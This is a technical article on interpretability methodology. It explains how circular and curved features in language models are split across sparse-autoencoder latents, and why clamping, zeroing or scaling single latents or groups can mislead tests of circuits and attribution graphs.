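# Testing circuits over circular and curved features: single latents, whole subspaces and movement along the curve

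## Circular features, sparse latents and how circuits are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the numbers inside it. One of its better-known findings is that, in several language models, the internal states for the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle. Some of these models can also answer questions such as "what day is two days after Monday?". A researcher then wants to know whether the model uses the circle to produce "Wednesday" or whether some other part of the model produces it. The usual test is to change the circle and watch the answer. This is difficult because the standard tools for taking a model's states apart tend to cut a circle into pieces, and changing one piece is not the same as moving the state from one day to another.

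Finding a circular feature in a model does not show that the model uses it to solve a task. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on 49 weekday problems, one for each combination of a starting day and a step of one to seven days. Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. GPT-2 solved 8, about as many as random guessing would, even though it also represents the days in a circle.

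### Activations, directions and latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it computes a list of numbers called the activation. In Mistral 7B this list has 4,096 entries, so an activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Much work in the field has assumed that every concept has its own direction, and that an activation is the sum of a few of these arrows, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. This is the older form of the linear representation hypothesis. Models seem to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, so the arrows cannot all be at right angles to each other, and researchers cannot read them directly from the raw coordinates.

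A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns such arrows from data. It has many more units than the activation has entries (65,536 in the ones that Engels and colleagues trained on Mistral 7B), but training pushes it to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. Each unit is a latent. A latent has a strength, which varies from one activation to the next, and a decoder direction, which stays fixed. For an activation x and a dictionary of m latents,

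x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + e

where zᵢ is the strength of latent i, dᵢ is its decoder direction and e is the error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. Some versions add a constant vector. Training makes e small while a penalty keeps most strengths at zero. Strengths never go below zero, so, as Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, note, the reconstructions fill a cone: latents can add their arrows but never subtract them. Transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders, which work across several layers at once, use the same kind of sum.

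### What makes a circle one feature

A circle needs at least two dimensions, but so does any pair of unrelated concepts. What makes the circle one feature and not two? Engels and colleagues answer with a definition. They take a feature to be a function that assigns a vector to each input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes divides its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

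- a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b);
- the data fall into two parts that never occur together, and on one of them b is constantly zero (a "mixture").

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are independent or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are reducible because they are independent. Although they occur together on every place name, Engels and colleagues see no need to treat them as one feature.

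Suppose points are spread evenly around a circle, each with coordinates a and b. Rotating the axes changes nothing, because the circle looks the same from every angle. Knowing a leaves at most two possible values for b, so the coordinates are not independent, which rules out one kind of split. A straight line meets a circle in at most two points, so no sizeable share of the data has b fixed at zero, which rules out the other.

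A one-hot code, by contrast, gives each day its own axis, with Monday as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), Tuesday as (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so on. Whenever the Monday coordinate is on, the other six are off. The code can therefore be split into seven one-dimensional features by separating Monday from the rest, then Tuesday from what remains, and so on. A sparse dictionary suits this code perfectly, with one latent per day.

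Seven sharp points on a circle are a borderline case. If the days of the week are equally common, a line through two of the points contains two sevenths of the data, so the points strictly meet the definition of a mixture. Engels and colleagues report that the days they found cluster in this way, at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbours. They replace the strict definition with two scores. One is the least information that a gives about b under any rotation, and the other is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin straight band. On the two scores combined, the days ranked 9th among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. Irreducibility in real models is thus a matter of degree. It is also purely statistical, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. It describes where the points lie, so a model could have an irreducible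 circle that no later layer uses.

The distinction may not matter much. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah observes that each point on a feature curve defines a ray from the origin, along which the meaning stays fixed and the intensity varies. He notes that each ray by itself looks like an ordinary one-dimensional feature. On this view, a circle is an infinite family of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged. Olah suggests that continuity would favour treating the family as one object. For instance, if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a true curve.

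Because the circle has no privileged rays, two latents of a sparse dictionary that spanned its plane would both have to be active on almost every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. When Engels and colleagues trained a toy autoencoder with ten latents on points from a circle, the decoder directions spread out around the circle and only some latents were active at any point, an arrangement known as tiling.

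### The curve, its subspace and the natural activations

The feature curve is the circle or other curve that a concept's values trace out. One number, such as an angle, specifies a position on it.

The subspace is the flat region that contains the curve. It is a plane for a perfect circle and has more dimensions for a curve that twists. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters so far in a line of text. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six directions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. The averages form a single twisting curve in those six dimensions, and ten latents reconstruct it closely. Most of the six-dimensional subspace lies off the curve, just as most of the plane containing the circle of days lies off the circle. For example, the centre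 of the circle is in the plane but doesn't represent any day.

Natural activations are the complete vectors that occur when the model runs on real text. An activation at the word "Monday" carries information about the topic, the grammar, the position in the sentence and much else, as well as the day. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of the few feature curves (or surfaces) active at that moment, so a single curve accounts for only part of it. They do not insist that real networks fit this description.

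These objects come apart in several ways that matter for experiments:

- Natural activations can leave the curve without leaving its subspace. Engels and colleagues found that the strongest direction of variation in the GPT-2 day group is a kind of intensity, which appears as the circle's radius, so that the whole shape resembles a cone more than a ring.
- A point can lie on the fitted curve and still correspond to no real input. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, computed a centroid for each day, meaning the average activation over all questions with that day as the answer, and drew a smooth curve through the seven centroids. Everything between the centroids is interpolation. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that a claim of continuity needs evidence of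 two kinds: that in-between activations occur naturally, and that they affect the model's behaviour as in-between values should.
- A day coordinate from one sentence and the remainder of an activation from another can each be ordinary while their combination never occurs.
- The subspace may not belong to the curve alone. Gurnee and colleagues warn that other features can share the same directions. They judged the risk smaller for character counts because that subspace is in use on nearly all tokens.

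Researchers use "manifold" for both the feature curve and the set of natural activations, so "off-manifold" has two meanings. Wurgaft and colleagues, for example, use it to describe straight paths that cut across their fitted curve. The second meaning, outside the region that natural activations occupy, matters more for testing a circuit because the model did not encounter such activations in training.

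### What a circuit claim says and how researchers test it

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts, together with the connections between them, that is supposed to explain a particular behaviour. The parts may be attention heads, neurons, subspaces or latents. An attribution graph, for example, is a circuit diagram of the latents active on one prompt. For the weekday question, one might claim that the circle at the token "Monday" holds the starting day, and that later layers combine its angle with the "two" to produce "Wednesday".

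A claim about a circular feature has to name a layer and a token position, because a circle can matter in one place and be absent from another. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B, which answers 92% of weekday questions correctly for steps of up to seven days. They found the circle at the day's token throughout the layers. The model combines the day and the step at the last token of the question in layer 18, but they found no reliable circle at that token until layers 22 to 25. Layer 18 computes an ordinary sum. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The model could therefore use the circle to carry the day into the calculation without doing the addition on the circle. Feucht and colleagues tested one model on forward-counting questions, so the finding may not extend to other models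 or kinds of question.

Researchers test circuit claims by overwriting part of an activation mid-computation and letting the model finish. To test whether a supposed day component is necessary, they run "two days after Monday", replace the component with its value from "two days after Thursday", and check whether the model stops answering "Wednesday". To test whether the component is sufficient, they run the Thursday question, insert the value from the Monday question, and check whether the model now answers "Wednesday".

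The two tests can pick out different parts of the same circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using the word embeddings, an attention head and a later neuron. Removing any of the three breaks the answer, so all three are necessary. Insertion identifies only the neuron, because restoring it also restores everything the other two would have passed on, while restoring either of the others alone is not enough.

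Successful insertions are also easy to overstate. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that these experiments show that overwriting a set of components changes the output on average, while papers often claim that those components are *the* mechanism. Another route through the model might have the same effect, and the model might have given the same answer without those components. A researcher who writes "Thursday" into the circle and gets "Saturday" has found a way to control the day, but has not shown that the model relies on it when nobody intervenes.

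Researchers who remove an activation must choose what to put in its place. Some use zero, some use the average over a dataset, and others use the value from a different input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite the argument that the last option is better because zeros and averages both take the model too far from activations that could actually occur. For example, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, their average is the centre, where no day lies.

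*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires four results before the evidence for a circuit counts as strong: insertion restores the behaviour, ablation (removal) destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. This standard is sensible, but it assumes that each intervention did what its name suggests. If an ablation pushes the activation off-manifold, the model may fail because it cannot process that state, and the failure would then be little evidence that the component was necessary.

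Researchers can intervene on a circular feature in three main ways:

- A single-latent intervention changes the strength of one latent from zᵢ to some chosen value, which moves the activation in a straight line along dᵢ and leaves the other latents' contributions as they were.
- A subspace intervention replaces all the coordinates within a chosen set of directions at once, for which Feucht and colleagues write h = hₒ + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀhₒ), where hₒ is the original activation, h_c comes from another prompt and the columns of R are the chosen directions.
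- An on-curve intervention carries the activation from Monday's place to Wednesday's by way of Tuesday's, following the curve by rotation or along a fitted line such as the one that Wurgaft and colleagues drew.

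## What clamping or zeroing one latent does to a circular feature

Where the activation ends up after clamping or zeroing one latent depends on how the dictionary divides the circle among its latents, particularly how many latents cover it and how many of those are active at once.

### Why a dictionary uses more latents than a circle needs

A dictionary needs at least three latents to rebuild a whole circle centered on the origin, because strengths cannot be negative and two latents reach only the wedge between their directions. If the circle has radius 1 and the three directions are 120° apart, two active latents can rebuild any point exactly, but a point midway between two directions needs a strength of 1 from each. A standard sparse autoencoder's training penalty is proportional to the total strength, which is 2 here. With n evenly spaced directions, the total at a point midway between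 neighbors is 1/cos(180°/n), which is 1.41 for four directions, 1.08 for eight and 1.01 for 24. Adding latents beyond the first three therefore lowers the penalty but doesn't let the dictionary rebuild any new points.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. Each latent became active on its own arc, and the total loss fell slowly as the arcs narrowed. The loss levelled off only after dozens of latents covered the circle.

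Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a more general version for features whose values fill a circle or a higher-dimensional sphere. Suppose the dictionary already has one latent for each axis of a plane and, for simplicity, that strengths can take either sign. The penalty shrinks each strength by a fixed amount λ, so the reconstruction falls short by λ along both axes, which is a diagonal error of length λ√2. Because λ√2 is larger than λ, an extra latent pointing along that diagonal reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so adding it lowers the average loss. The proof covers only this penalty, not dictionaries that keep a fixed number of latents active.

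When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points whose radius varied between 0.5 and 2, the latents did not tile, and adding more soon stopped helping. They consider this arguably their most important observation, but leave open whether real features resemble this case or the one where latents tile. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2's representations of the days of the week do vary in radius, so we need evidence from real dictionaries to settle whether their latents split such curves.

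### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues describe three regimes:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the curve's subspace, with no more latents than the subspace has dimensions. The same latents are active everywhere on the curve, and only their relative strengths change.
- In shattering, each latent is active on one stretch of the curve and nearly silent elsewhere. Moving along the curve switches one latent off and the next one on, so a longer curve needs more latents.
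- In dilution, several latents cover each stretch in parallel, and the active sets at nearby points overlap heavily. The whole group is often about ten times larger than the dimension of the subspace.

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. Bhalla and colleagues tell the regimes apart by fitting a statistical model of which latents are active together, adjusting for how often each is active overall. In a captured group every pair tends to be active together, in a shattered group the latents exclude each other, and a diluted group has a mixture of both patterns. By their definition, capturing a circle takes two latents. Since strengths cannot be negative, this works only if a constant shift places the whole circle inside the wedge between the two arrows.

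The first test used artificial data with a known answer. Each input combined four of 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. The dictionary captured the shapes best when it could use about four latents per input.

They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. One type penalises the total strength of the active latents. The others use a threshold for each latent (JumpReLU), a fixed number of active latents per activation (TopK), a fixed average number across each batch (BatchTopK), or nested groups of latents (Matryoshka). The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens of text. They analysed only the dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

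The test curves included days, years, ages, temperatures and colours. For each one, Bhalla and colleagues picked the latent whose decoder direction explained the most variation, then the one that explained the most of what remained, and so on. They rebuilt the curve from the latents picked so far, at the strengths the dictionary gave them. The reconstruction levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the dimension of the subspace, whereas for a circle it would level off after about two latents if the dictionaries captured the curves. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current dictionaries are in the dilution regime. They averaged the result over all the curves and dictionary types, so we can't tell from it how many latents the days alone occupy in any one dictionary.

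Individual latents were still selective. In the subspace of the days, different latents dominated the regions around different days, and the borders between regions depended on the type of dictionary. The years were less cleanly divided, because many latents responded to the last digit and became active every ten years, while others encoded the decade. A last-digit latent is active at many places on the curve, so clamping it does not move the activation to a single point. Bhalla and colleagues also found that decoder directions matched poorly from one dictionary to another, although the shapes traced by groups of latents agreed closely. A researcher who clamps "the Tuesday latent" may therefore get a different result with a different dictionary for the same model.

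Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a tidier case. In a crosscoder with 10 million latents, Gurnee and colleagues found ten whose average strength rose and fell smoothly with the count. On one prompt, the active latents covered roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters. The ranges widen at higher counts, and usually two latents are active at a given count. Blending the two or three active neighbours reproduces the whole curve, with slight kinks near the decoder directions. Ten is slightly more latents than capture would allow in a six-dimensional subspace.

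Dictionaries of different sizes divided the counts in much the same way, which is evidence against larger dictionaries splitting them ever more finely. Gurnee and colleagues did find some splitting by other properties. Of three latents covering about 20 to 45 characters, one was active at every line width, another was more active on wide lines, and the third was more active near the end of the line.

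Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents in Mistral 7B that respond to month names. The 12 that contribute most to the ring of months account for only 28% of the group's activity on month-name tokens. The other 65 may carry information about something other than which month it is, but a researcher who picks a month latent by looking at the examples that activate it most could easily pick one of them.

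### Zeroing one of seven latents

Suppose seven latents, one for each day of the week, share a circle of radius 1, with decoder directions 51.4° apart. An activation exactly on Monday's direction has the Monday latent at strength 1 and the others at 0. An activation between two adjacent directions uses only those two latents. This simplification ignores dilution and any structure outside the plane. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports such structure for days and months, with a clear ripple in a third direction for the months.

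When the point lies exactly at Monday, the Monday latent is the only active one, so zeroing it moves the point to the centre of the circle, equally far from all seven days. This is roughly what people expect an ablation to do.

At a point midway between Monday and Tuesday, the Monday and Tuesday latents each have strength 1/(2 cos 25.7°), or 0.555. Zeroing the Monday latent leaves only 0.555 of the Tuesday arrow. This reduces the radius from 1 to 0.555 and also turns the point by 25.7°, half a day towards Tuesday.

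Points elsewhere on the arc give other mixtures. At an angle θ past Monday, the strengths are

Monday: sin(51.4° − θ) / sin 51.4°

Tuesday: sin θ / sin 51.4°

At 10° past Monday, zeroing the Monday latent leaves a faint Tuesday at radius 0.222, while zeroing the Tuesday latent leaves a nearly intact Monday at radius 0.846. The effect of zeroing therefore depends on the input, even for the same latent in the same model.

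Activations midway between two days may be rare, because those that Engels and colleagues examined cluster at the seven corners. For character counts, two latents are normally active at once. At a count of 50, zeroing the latent for 35 to 55 characters leaves the one for 45 to 65, which would raise the apparent count. It would also shorten the activation's component in the character-count subspace, whose length Gurnee and colleagues interpret as the model's confidence in its count. Zeroing one latent to delete the count could therefore leave the model with a higher count and less confidence in it.

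### Clamping a latent for another day

Clamping a new latent does not change the old one. If we start with an exact Monday and clamp the Thursday latent, three days later, to strength 1, the Monday latent also stays at 1. The two arrows are 154.3° apart, so they mostly cancel. Their sum has a radius of 0.445 and points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

A later layer could score each day by how well the activation lines up with that day's direction (the cosine of the angle between them, times the radius). An unaltered Monday would then score 1.00 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less than zero for the rest. After the clamp, the Monday and Thursday latents are active, but those days score only 0.10 each, while Tuesday and Wednesday score 0.40 each with their latents at zero.

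Clamping the latent to a higher value moves the point closer to the intended day. With the Thursday latent at 3, the point lies 2.8 days on, close to Thursday, but its radius is 2.14, more than twice that of any natural day in the example. The table gives the same calculation for the nearer days.

| Latent clamped on a Monday activation | Position at strength 1 | Radius at strength 1 | Position at strength 3 | Radius at strength 3 |
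| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday | 0.5 days on | 1.80 | 0.8 days on | 3.71 |
| Wednesday | 1.0 days on | 1.25 | 1.6 days on | 2.94 |
| Thursday | 1.5 days on | 0.445 | 2.8 days on | 2.14 |

The Wednesday row is the easiest to misinterpret. Clamping the Wednesday latent to its ordinary strength makes the activation point exactly in the Tuesday direction. If the model then answers as if the day were Tuesday, a researcher might conclude that the latent is mislabelled, even though the label is correct and the model is reading the circle correctly.

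### The general formula

Clamping latent i from its present strength zᵢ to a value c gives

x′ = x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

Zeroing is the case c = 0. On a circle, write r for the starting radius, δ for the change c − zᵢ, and φ for the angle from the starting point to the decoder direction. Then

new radius = √(r² + δ² + 2rδ cos φ)

tan(angle turned) = δ sin φ / (r + δ cos φ)

where the signs of the numerator and denominator determine the quadrant. As δ grows, the angle approaches φ without reaching it, and the radius grows without limit.

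A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so at most one nonzero change, δ = −2r cos φ, puts the point back on the circle. For the Thursday latent this change is 1.80, and it moves the point 2.5 days on from Monday, midway between Wednesday and Thursday. Because seven is odd, the second crossing falls midway between two days for every latent in the example when the point starts at an exact day, so no setting of a single latent turns an exact Monday into another exact day.

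Twelve evenly spaced months behave differently. If the starting month is January, clamping the May latent to strength 1 gives exactly March, at radius 1. Only the opposite month, July, works as intended, because clamping its latent to 2 cancels January and leaves July at radius 1.

*Spokes, not a Ring* argues that the regions between the seven weekday representations don't correspond to meaningful intermediate states. If so, a point 1.5 or 2.5 days further around the circle may not represent anything, whatever its radius.

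Researchers apply the change in different ways. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) clamps a latent to a chosen value c and decodes the edited set of strengths. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) adds a multiple α of the decoder direction to the activation. Addition always moves the point by α, whereas clamping moves it by c − zᵢ, which is smaller if the latent was already active. If the latent was stronger than c, the clamp pushes the point backwards. If the experimenter passes on only the decoded sum, the activation also loses its error term e. With a dictionary that explains 85% of the variance, this removes the other 15% in addition to making the intended change. Adding e back, as the formula above assumes, avoids this.

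### When the latents share a "this is a day" component

The seven decoder directions may share a part that marks the word as a day. Suppose each direction is the sum of this shared part and a circular part, at right angles to it, that points towards one particular day. The activations for the days then form a ring some distance from the origin, or a cone if their intensity also varies.

If the Monday latent carries both the shared part and the circular part, zeroing it on an exact Monday removes both and moves the point to the origin, where the feature contributes nothing. If the dictionary has a separate latent for the shared part, zeroing the Monday latent moves the point to the centre of the ring, which means "a day, but no particular one". The decoder directions can help show which case holds. In the flat example, the directions for Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90. If each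 day's latent also included a shared part as large as its circular part, the cosine would be 0.05.

Clamping a second latent adds the shared "day" part again. With Monday and Thursday both at 1, the activation has twice the usual shared part but only 0.445 of the usual circular part, so the circular part is 22% of its natural size relative to the shared part. With Thursday at 3, it is 54%. This ratio may matter more than the radius, because language models typically rescale an activation before a layer uses it. Rescaling could correct a radius of 2.14 on the flat circle, but it leaves the ratio unchanged. On a cone, making a natural Monday stronger or weaker keeps it on the surface, while mixing in Thursday moves it inside.

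The shared part also prevents exact reconstruction at midpoints. With both latents at 0.555, the circular part is correct but the shared "day" part is 11% too large. With both at 0.5, the shared part is correct but the circular part is 10% too small. In either case, zeroing one latent halves the shared part and rotates the point.

### Captured and diluted circles

The seven-latent circle is close to pure shattering. In a captured circle, by contrast, the two latents act as coordinate axes, and both matter for every day of the week. Fixing one at any value flattens the circle onto a line. If one axis runs through Monday, fixing the other makes Tuesday and Sunday coincide, because they are mirror images across the Monday axis. A researcher would see damage across the whole week and could not call the fixed latent "the Monday latent".

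Dilution causes the opposite problem. Suppose four nearly parallel latents represent Monday, each at strength 0.25. Zeroing one leaves a radius of 0.75 at the same angle, and the model may well answer as before. That would not show that the circle is irrelevant, and tests of circuits made of such latents risk the same mistake. Bhalla and colleagues place current dictionaries in this regime, so zeroing one latent on a curve should often have a weak effect.

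Neighbouring latents complicate clamping too. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, note that pushing along one decoder direction also shifts the activation along every other direction, in proportion to the cosine between the two. In the seven-latent circle, a push of 1 towards Thursday raises the scores for Wednesday and Friday by 0.62 each and lowers Monday's by 0.90. Khan and colleagues found that refusal-linked latents with close neighbours needed smaller pushes to raise the refusal rate. In the clearest case, layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between crowding and the necessary push was −0.546. They suggest that the neighbours help because they promote refusal too. On a feature curve the neighbours stand for other values, so I expect crowding to blur the day instead.

 

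### Does leaving the curve explain brittle steering?

Bhalla and colleagues use tiling to explain the common complaint that steering a model through single latents is often ineffective or brittle. They write that if a latent stands for one patch of a curve, changing it "pushes representations off the manifold rather than moving coherently along it", where the manifold is the feature curve.

The arithmetic above shows that on a tiled circle, nearly every change to a single latent moves the point off the curve. To explain earlier negative results, Bhalla and colleagues hypothesize in their introduction that this is why steering fails, but they don't test the hypothesis in the main text or the appendices. Their only interventions on the model move activations between centroids, without using the latents.

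The complaint has mixed support. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and containing the target concept. Autoencoder latents scored 0.165, steering along the difference between two average activations scored 0.239, and a method that trains a single direction for the task scored 0.543. But the same review notes that the comparison changes with the choice of latents, and *Steering LLMs?* argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Single latents sometimes work very well. In another case from the review, adding harmful intent cut accuracy to 48.1%, and steering against one refusal latent brought it back to 93%.

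Poorly chosen latents could therefore explain some of the failures. Other possible causes are that the chosen latent carries only a small share of the concept, or that the steering was too strong. In an experiment unrelated to curves, Khan and colleagues had to discard about 24% of their results at layer 20 because the steered text had degenerated.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) comes closer to a test by comparing steering along a straight line with steering along a fitted curve. It finds that the straight line produces predictions further from the intended distribution. However, that line runs between centroids, not along a latent's decoder direction.

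The seven-latent circle suggests a more direct experiment, which is to clamp a Thursday latent on a Monday prompt. If the geometry is the cause, clamping the latent to its usual strength should make Tuesday and Wednesday rank above both Monday and Thursday, and clamping it harder should make Thursday rank first. There would be no reason to expect that order if the problem were instead a badly chosen latent, or one that carries only part of the concept.

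## Testing attribution graphs whose latents share a curve

Researchers often clamp latents to check an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic builds and tests such graphs. Each active latent is a separate node, so when several latents share a curve, one quantity is spread over several nodes. This can make both the graph and its tests misleading.

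### Building the graph

A layer of a language model consists mainly of attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the activation at each position separately. MLPs are hard to interpret directly, so Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate them. Each of its latents takes the activation at one layer as input and can add to the imitated MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

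The imitation is imperfect. For an 18-layer research model, their largest transcoder had 10 million latents. When it replaced all the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. For any single prompt, however, they can get an exact match and read a graph from it:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on each other position) and the scale factors that normalise its activations. Keep both fixed from then on.
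2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's latents, and add back the error, meaning the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation.
3. Draw an edge from each active latent to each later one, with weight A = a × w. Here a is the source latent's strength, and w is how much each unit of that strength adds to the target's input through the fixed attention heads and the direct connections between layers.
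4. Add nodes for the input tokens, the possible outputs and the errors. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the graph doesn't explain where the errors come from.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and lose about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

Because attention and normalisation are fixed, a latent's incoming edges sum to its total input, and the latent is active if that total exceeds its threshold.

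A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group latents by hand into "supernodes". In a prompt for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so researchers put them in one supernode. An edge between two supernodes sums over the latents in the source and averages over those in the target. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

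### Perturbing the graph

The rebuilt network matches the original on its prompt by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. To test whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues change some latents and check whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. They choose a supernode, a range of layers and a factor M, and multiply the strength of every latent in the supernode by M. They compute the resulting MLP outputs once, hold the MLPs in the range at those values, and recompute the layers after the range, so only later MLPs can react to the change. Attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

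This is called constrained patching. Iterative patching also recomputes the latents inside the range, which captures more of the consequences, but errors build up as the activation is repeatedly encoded and decoded.

The usual factor is −1, which reverses each latent's contribution. Ameisen and colleagues use it because setting latents to zero often fails to change the prediction meaningfully. In the acronym graph, a supernode containing a single latent had only a minor effect at −1 and a visible one at −5. The team also typically tries several layer ranges and reports the one with the largest effect. Using a negative factor instead of zero and selecting the layer range this way both make an effect easier to find.

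Some of the graph's predictions are almost certain to hold because, with attention fixed, a latent's direct effect on the next latent follows from the same weights that produced the edge. Tests of effects further along the graph are more informative, for example whether suppressing latent A, which excites B, also weakens C, which B excites.

Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later latents. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence predicted by the graphs was 0.72. In a broader comparison, perturbations changed the original and rebuilt networks in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers.

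### A character count as several nodes

Gurnee and colleagues studied a line-break prompt that shows how a curve appears in an attribution graph. The prompt ends with "called", and the next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit on the line. Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts a line break with probability 0.79.

In the graph, latents for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line together activate latents for the distance from the limit. These distance latents combine with a latent that promotes "aluminum" to activate one that predicts a line break. The two position latents active on "called" are the overlapping pair described earlier, for 35–55 and 45–65 characters. The true count is 42, so the ranges are only approximate. Since both latents represent the same number, we should expect parallel edges from them to many of the same later latents. More position latents are active on the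 word before "called".

The geometric description is shorter than the description in terms of latents. Geometrically, an attention head rotates the curve of character counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head then attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. In terms of latents, this one rotation becomes a list of pairs, each matching a count latent with a width latent. If n latents cover the counts and m cover the widths, there are up to n × m pairs. The strongest pair that Gurnee and colleagues found matched a latent for current counts of 35 to 50 with a latent for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters.

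Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax". They think a graph of latents may describe the computation truly, but in a needlessly complicated way if the researcher stops there. They also say the latents made the discovery possible. Their first attempt, which used only probes and patching, went badly because they didn't know they had to separate line width from character count, or that the model stores the width only at line breaks. Researchers can also describe the curve directly only if they can already name and measure the quantity it represents, which is harder for more complex concepts.

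### False negatives from overlapping latents

The complexity tax also affects testing, because zeroing different latents on the same curve could lead to opposite conclusions about whether the count matters. Suppose a researcher zeroes the 35–55 latent on the "aluminum" prompt. The 45–65 latent remains, so the apparent count goes up (see the previous section). A longer line also calls for a line break, so the model will probably still predict one, and the researcher may conclude that the count doesn't matter. Zeroing the 45–65 latent instead lowers the apparent count and could make "aluminum" seem to fit, which would suggest that the count does matter.

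Overlap can hide an effect even when both latents push the output in the same direction. Suppose the count adds 4 to the line break's score relative to "aluminum", with 2 coming through each latent, and the line break leads by 3 overall. If these are the only two options, the line break has a probability of 95%. Zeroing either latent alone cuts its lead to 1 and its probability to 73%. Zeroing both puts "aluminum" ahead and lowers the line break's probability to 27%. A researcher who looks only at the top answer and tests one latent at a time would find no effect from either.

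The correlation of 0.72 doesn't rule this out, because it compares each latent's predicted influence with the effect of ablating that same latent. If two latents each carry half of a quantity, the graph can predict both half-sized effects correctly while the researcher still underestimates the quantity's effect. Pruning can make the problem worse because it ranks latents individually, so it may drop several that have little influence each but a lot together.

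Overlap may also explain some of the large negative factors. If four parallel latents each carry a quarter of a value, cancelling the whole value by scaling only one of them requires a factor of −3. Ameisen and colleagues suspect more generally that their perturbations don't fully capture mechanisms, so needing a factor of −5 is not by itself evidence of a curve.

### Edges that duplicate or cancel

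When the activation in the simplified weekday circle is midway between Monday and Tuesday, the Monday and Tuesday latents each have strength 0.555. A later latent that reads the direction midway between the two days receives an edge of 0.50 from each of them. Together, the two edges carry a single piece of information, the position on the circle.

Suppose instead that the later latent reads the direction at right angles to that one. It receives +0.24 from Tuesday and −0.24 from Monday, which cancel, so the circle as a whole contributes nothing. Zeroing the Monday latent would still raise the later latent's input by 0.24, and the researcher would see an effect that exists only because the test removed one of the two cancelling inputs.

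The influence score that Ameisen and colleagues use for pruning doesn't account for such cancellation, because it discards the signs of the edges before adding up the paths, so both latents would count as influential. Putting them in one supernode fixes this if the edge between supernodes keeps the signs. But Ameisen and colleagues' rule of thumb is to group latents whose effects on later nodes have the same sign, and neighbours on a curve can meet that condition for some targets but not others.

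### Scaling a group doesn't move it along the curve

Clamping a whole supernode avoids some of these errors. However, multiplying all its latents by the same factor keeps their ratio fixed, and that ratio determines the position on the curve. A positive factor makes the day or count stronger or weaker without changing which one it is, and a factor of zero removes it. The test can therefore show that the quantity matters, but not that the model uses its particular value.

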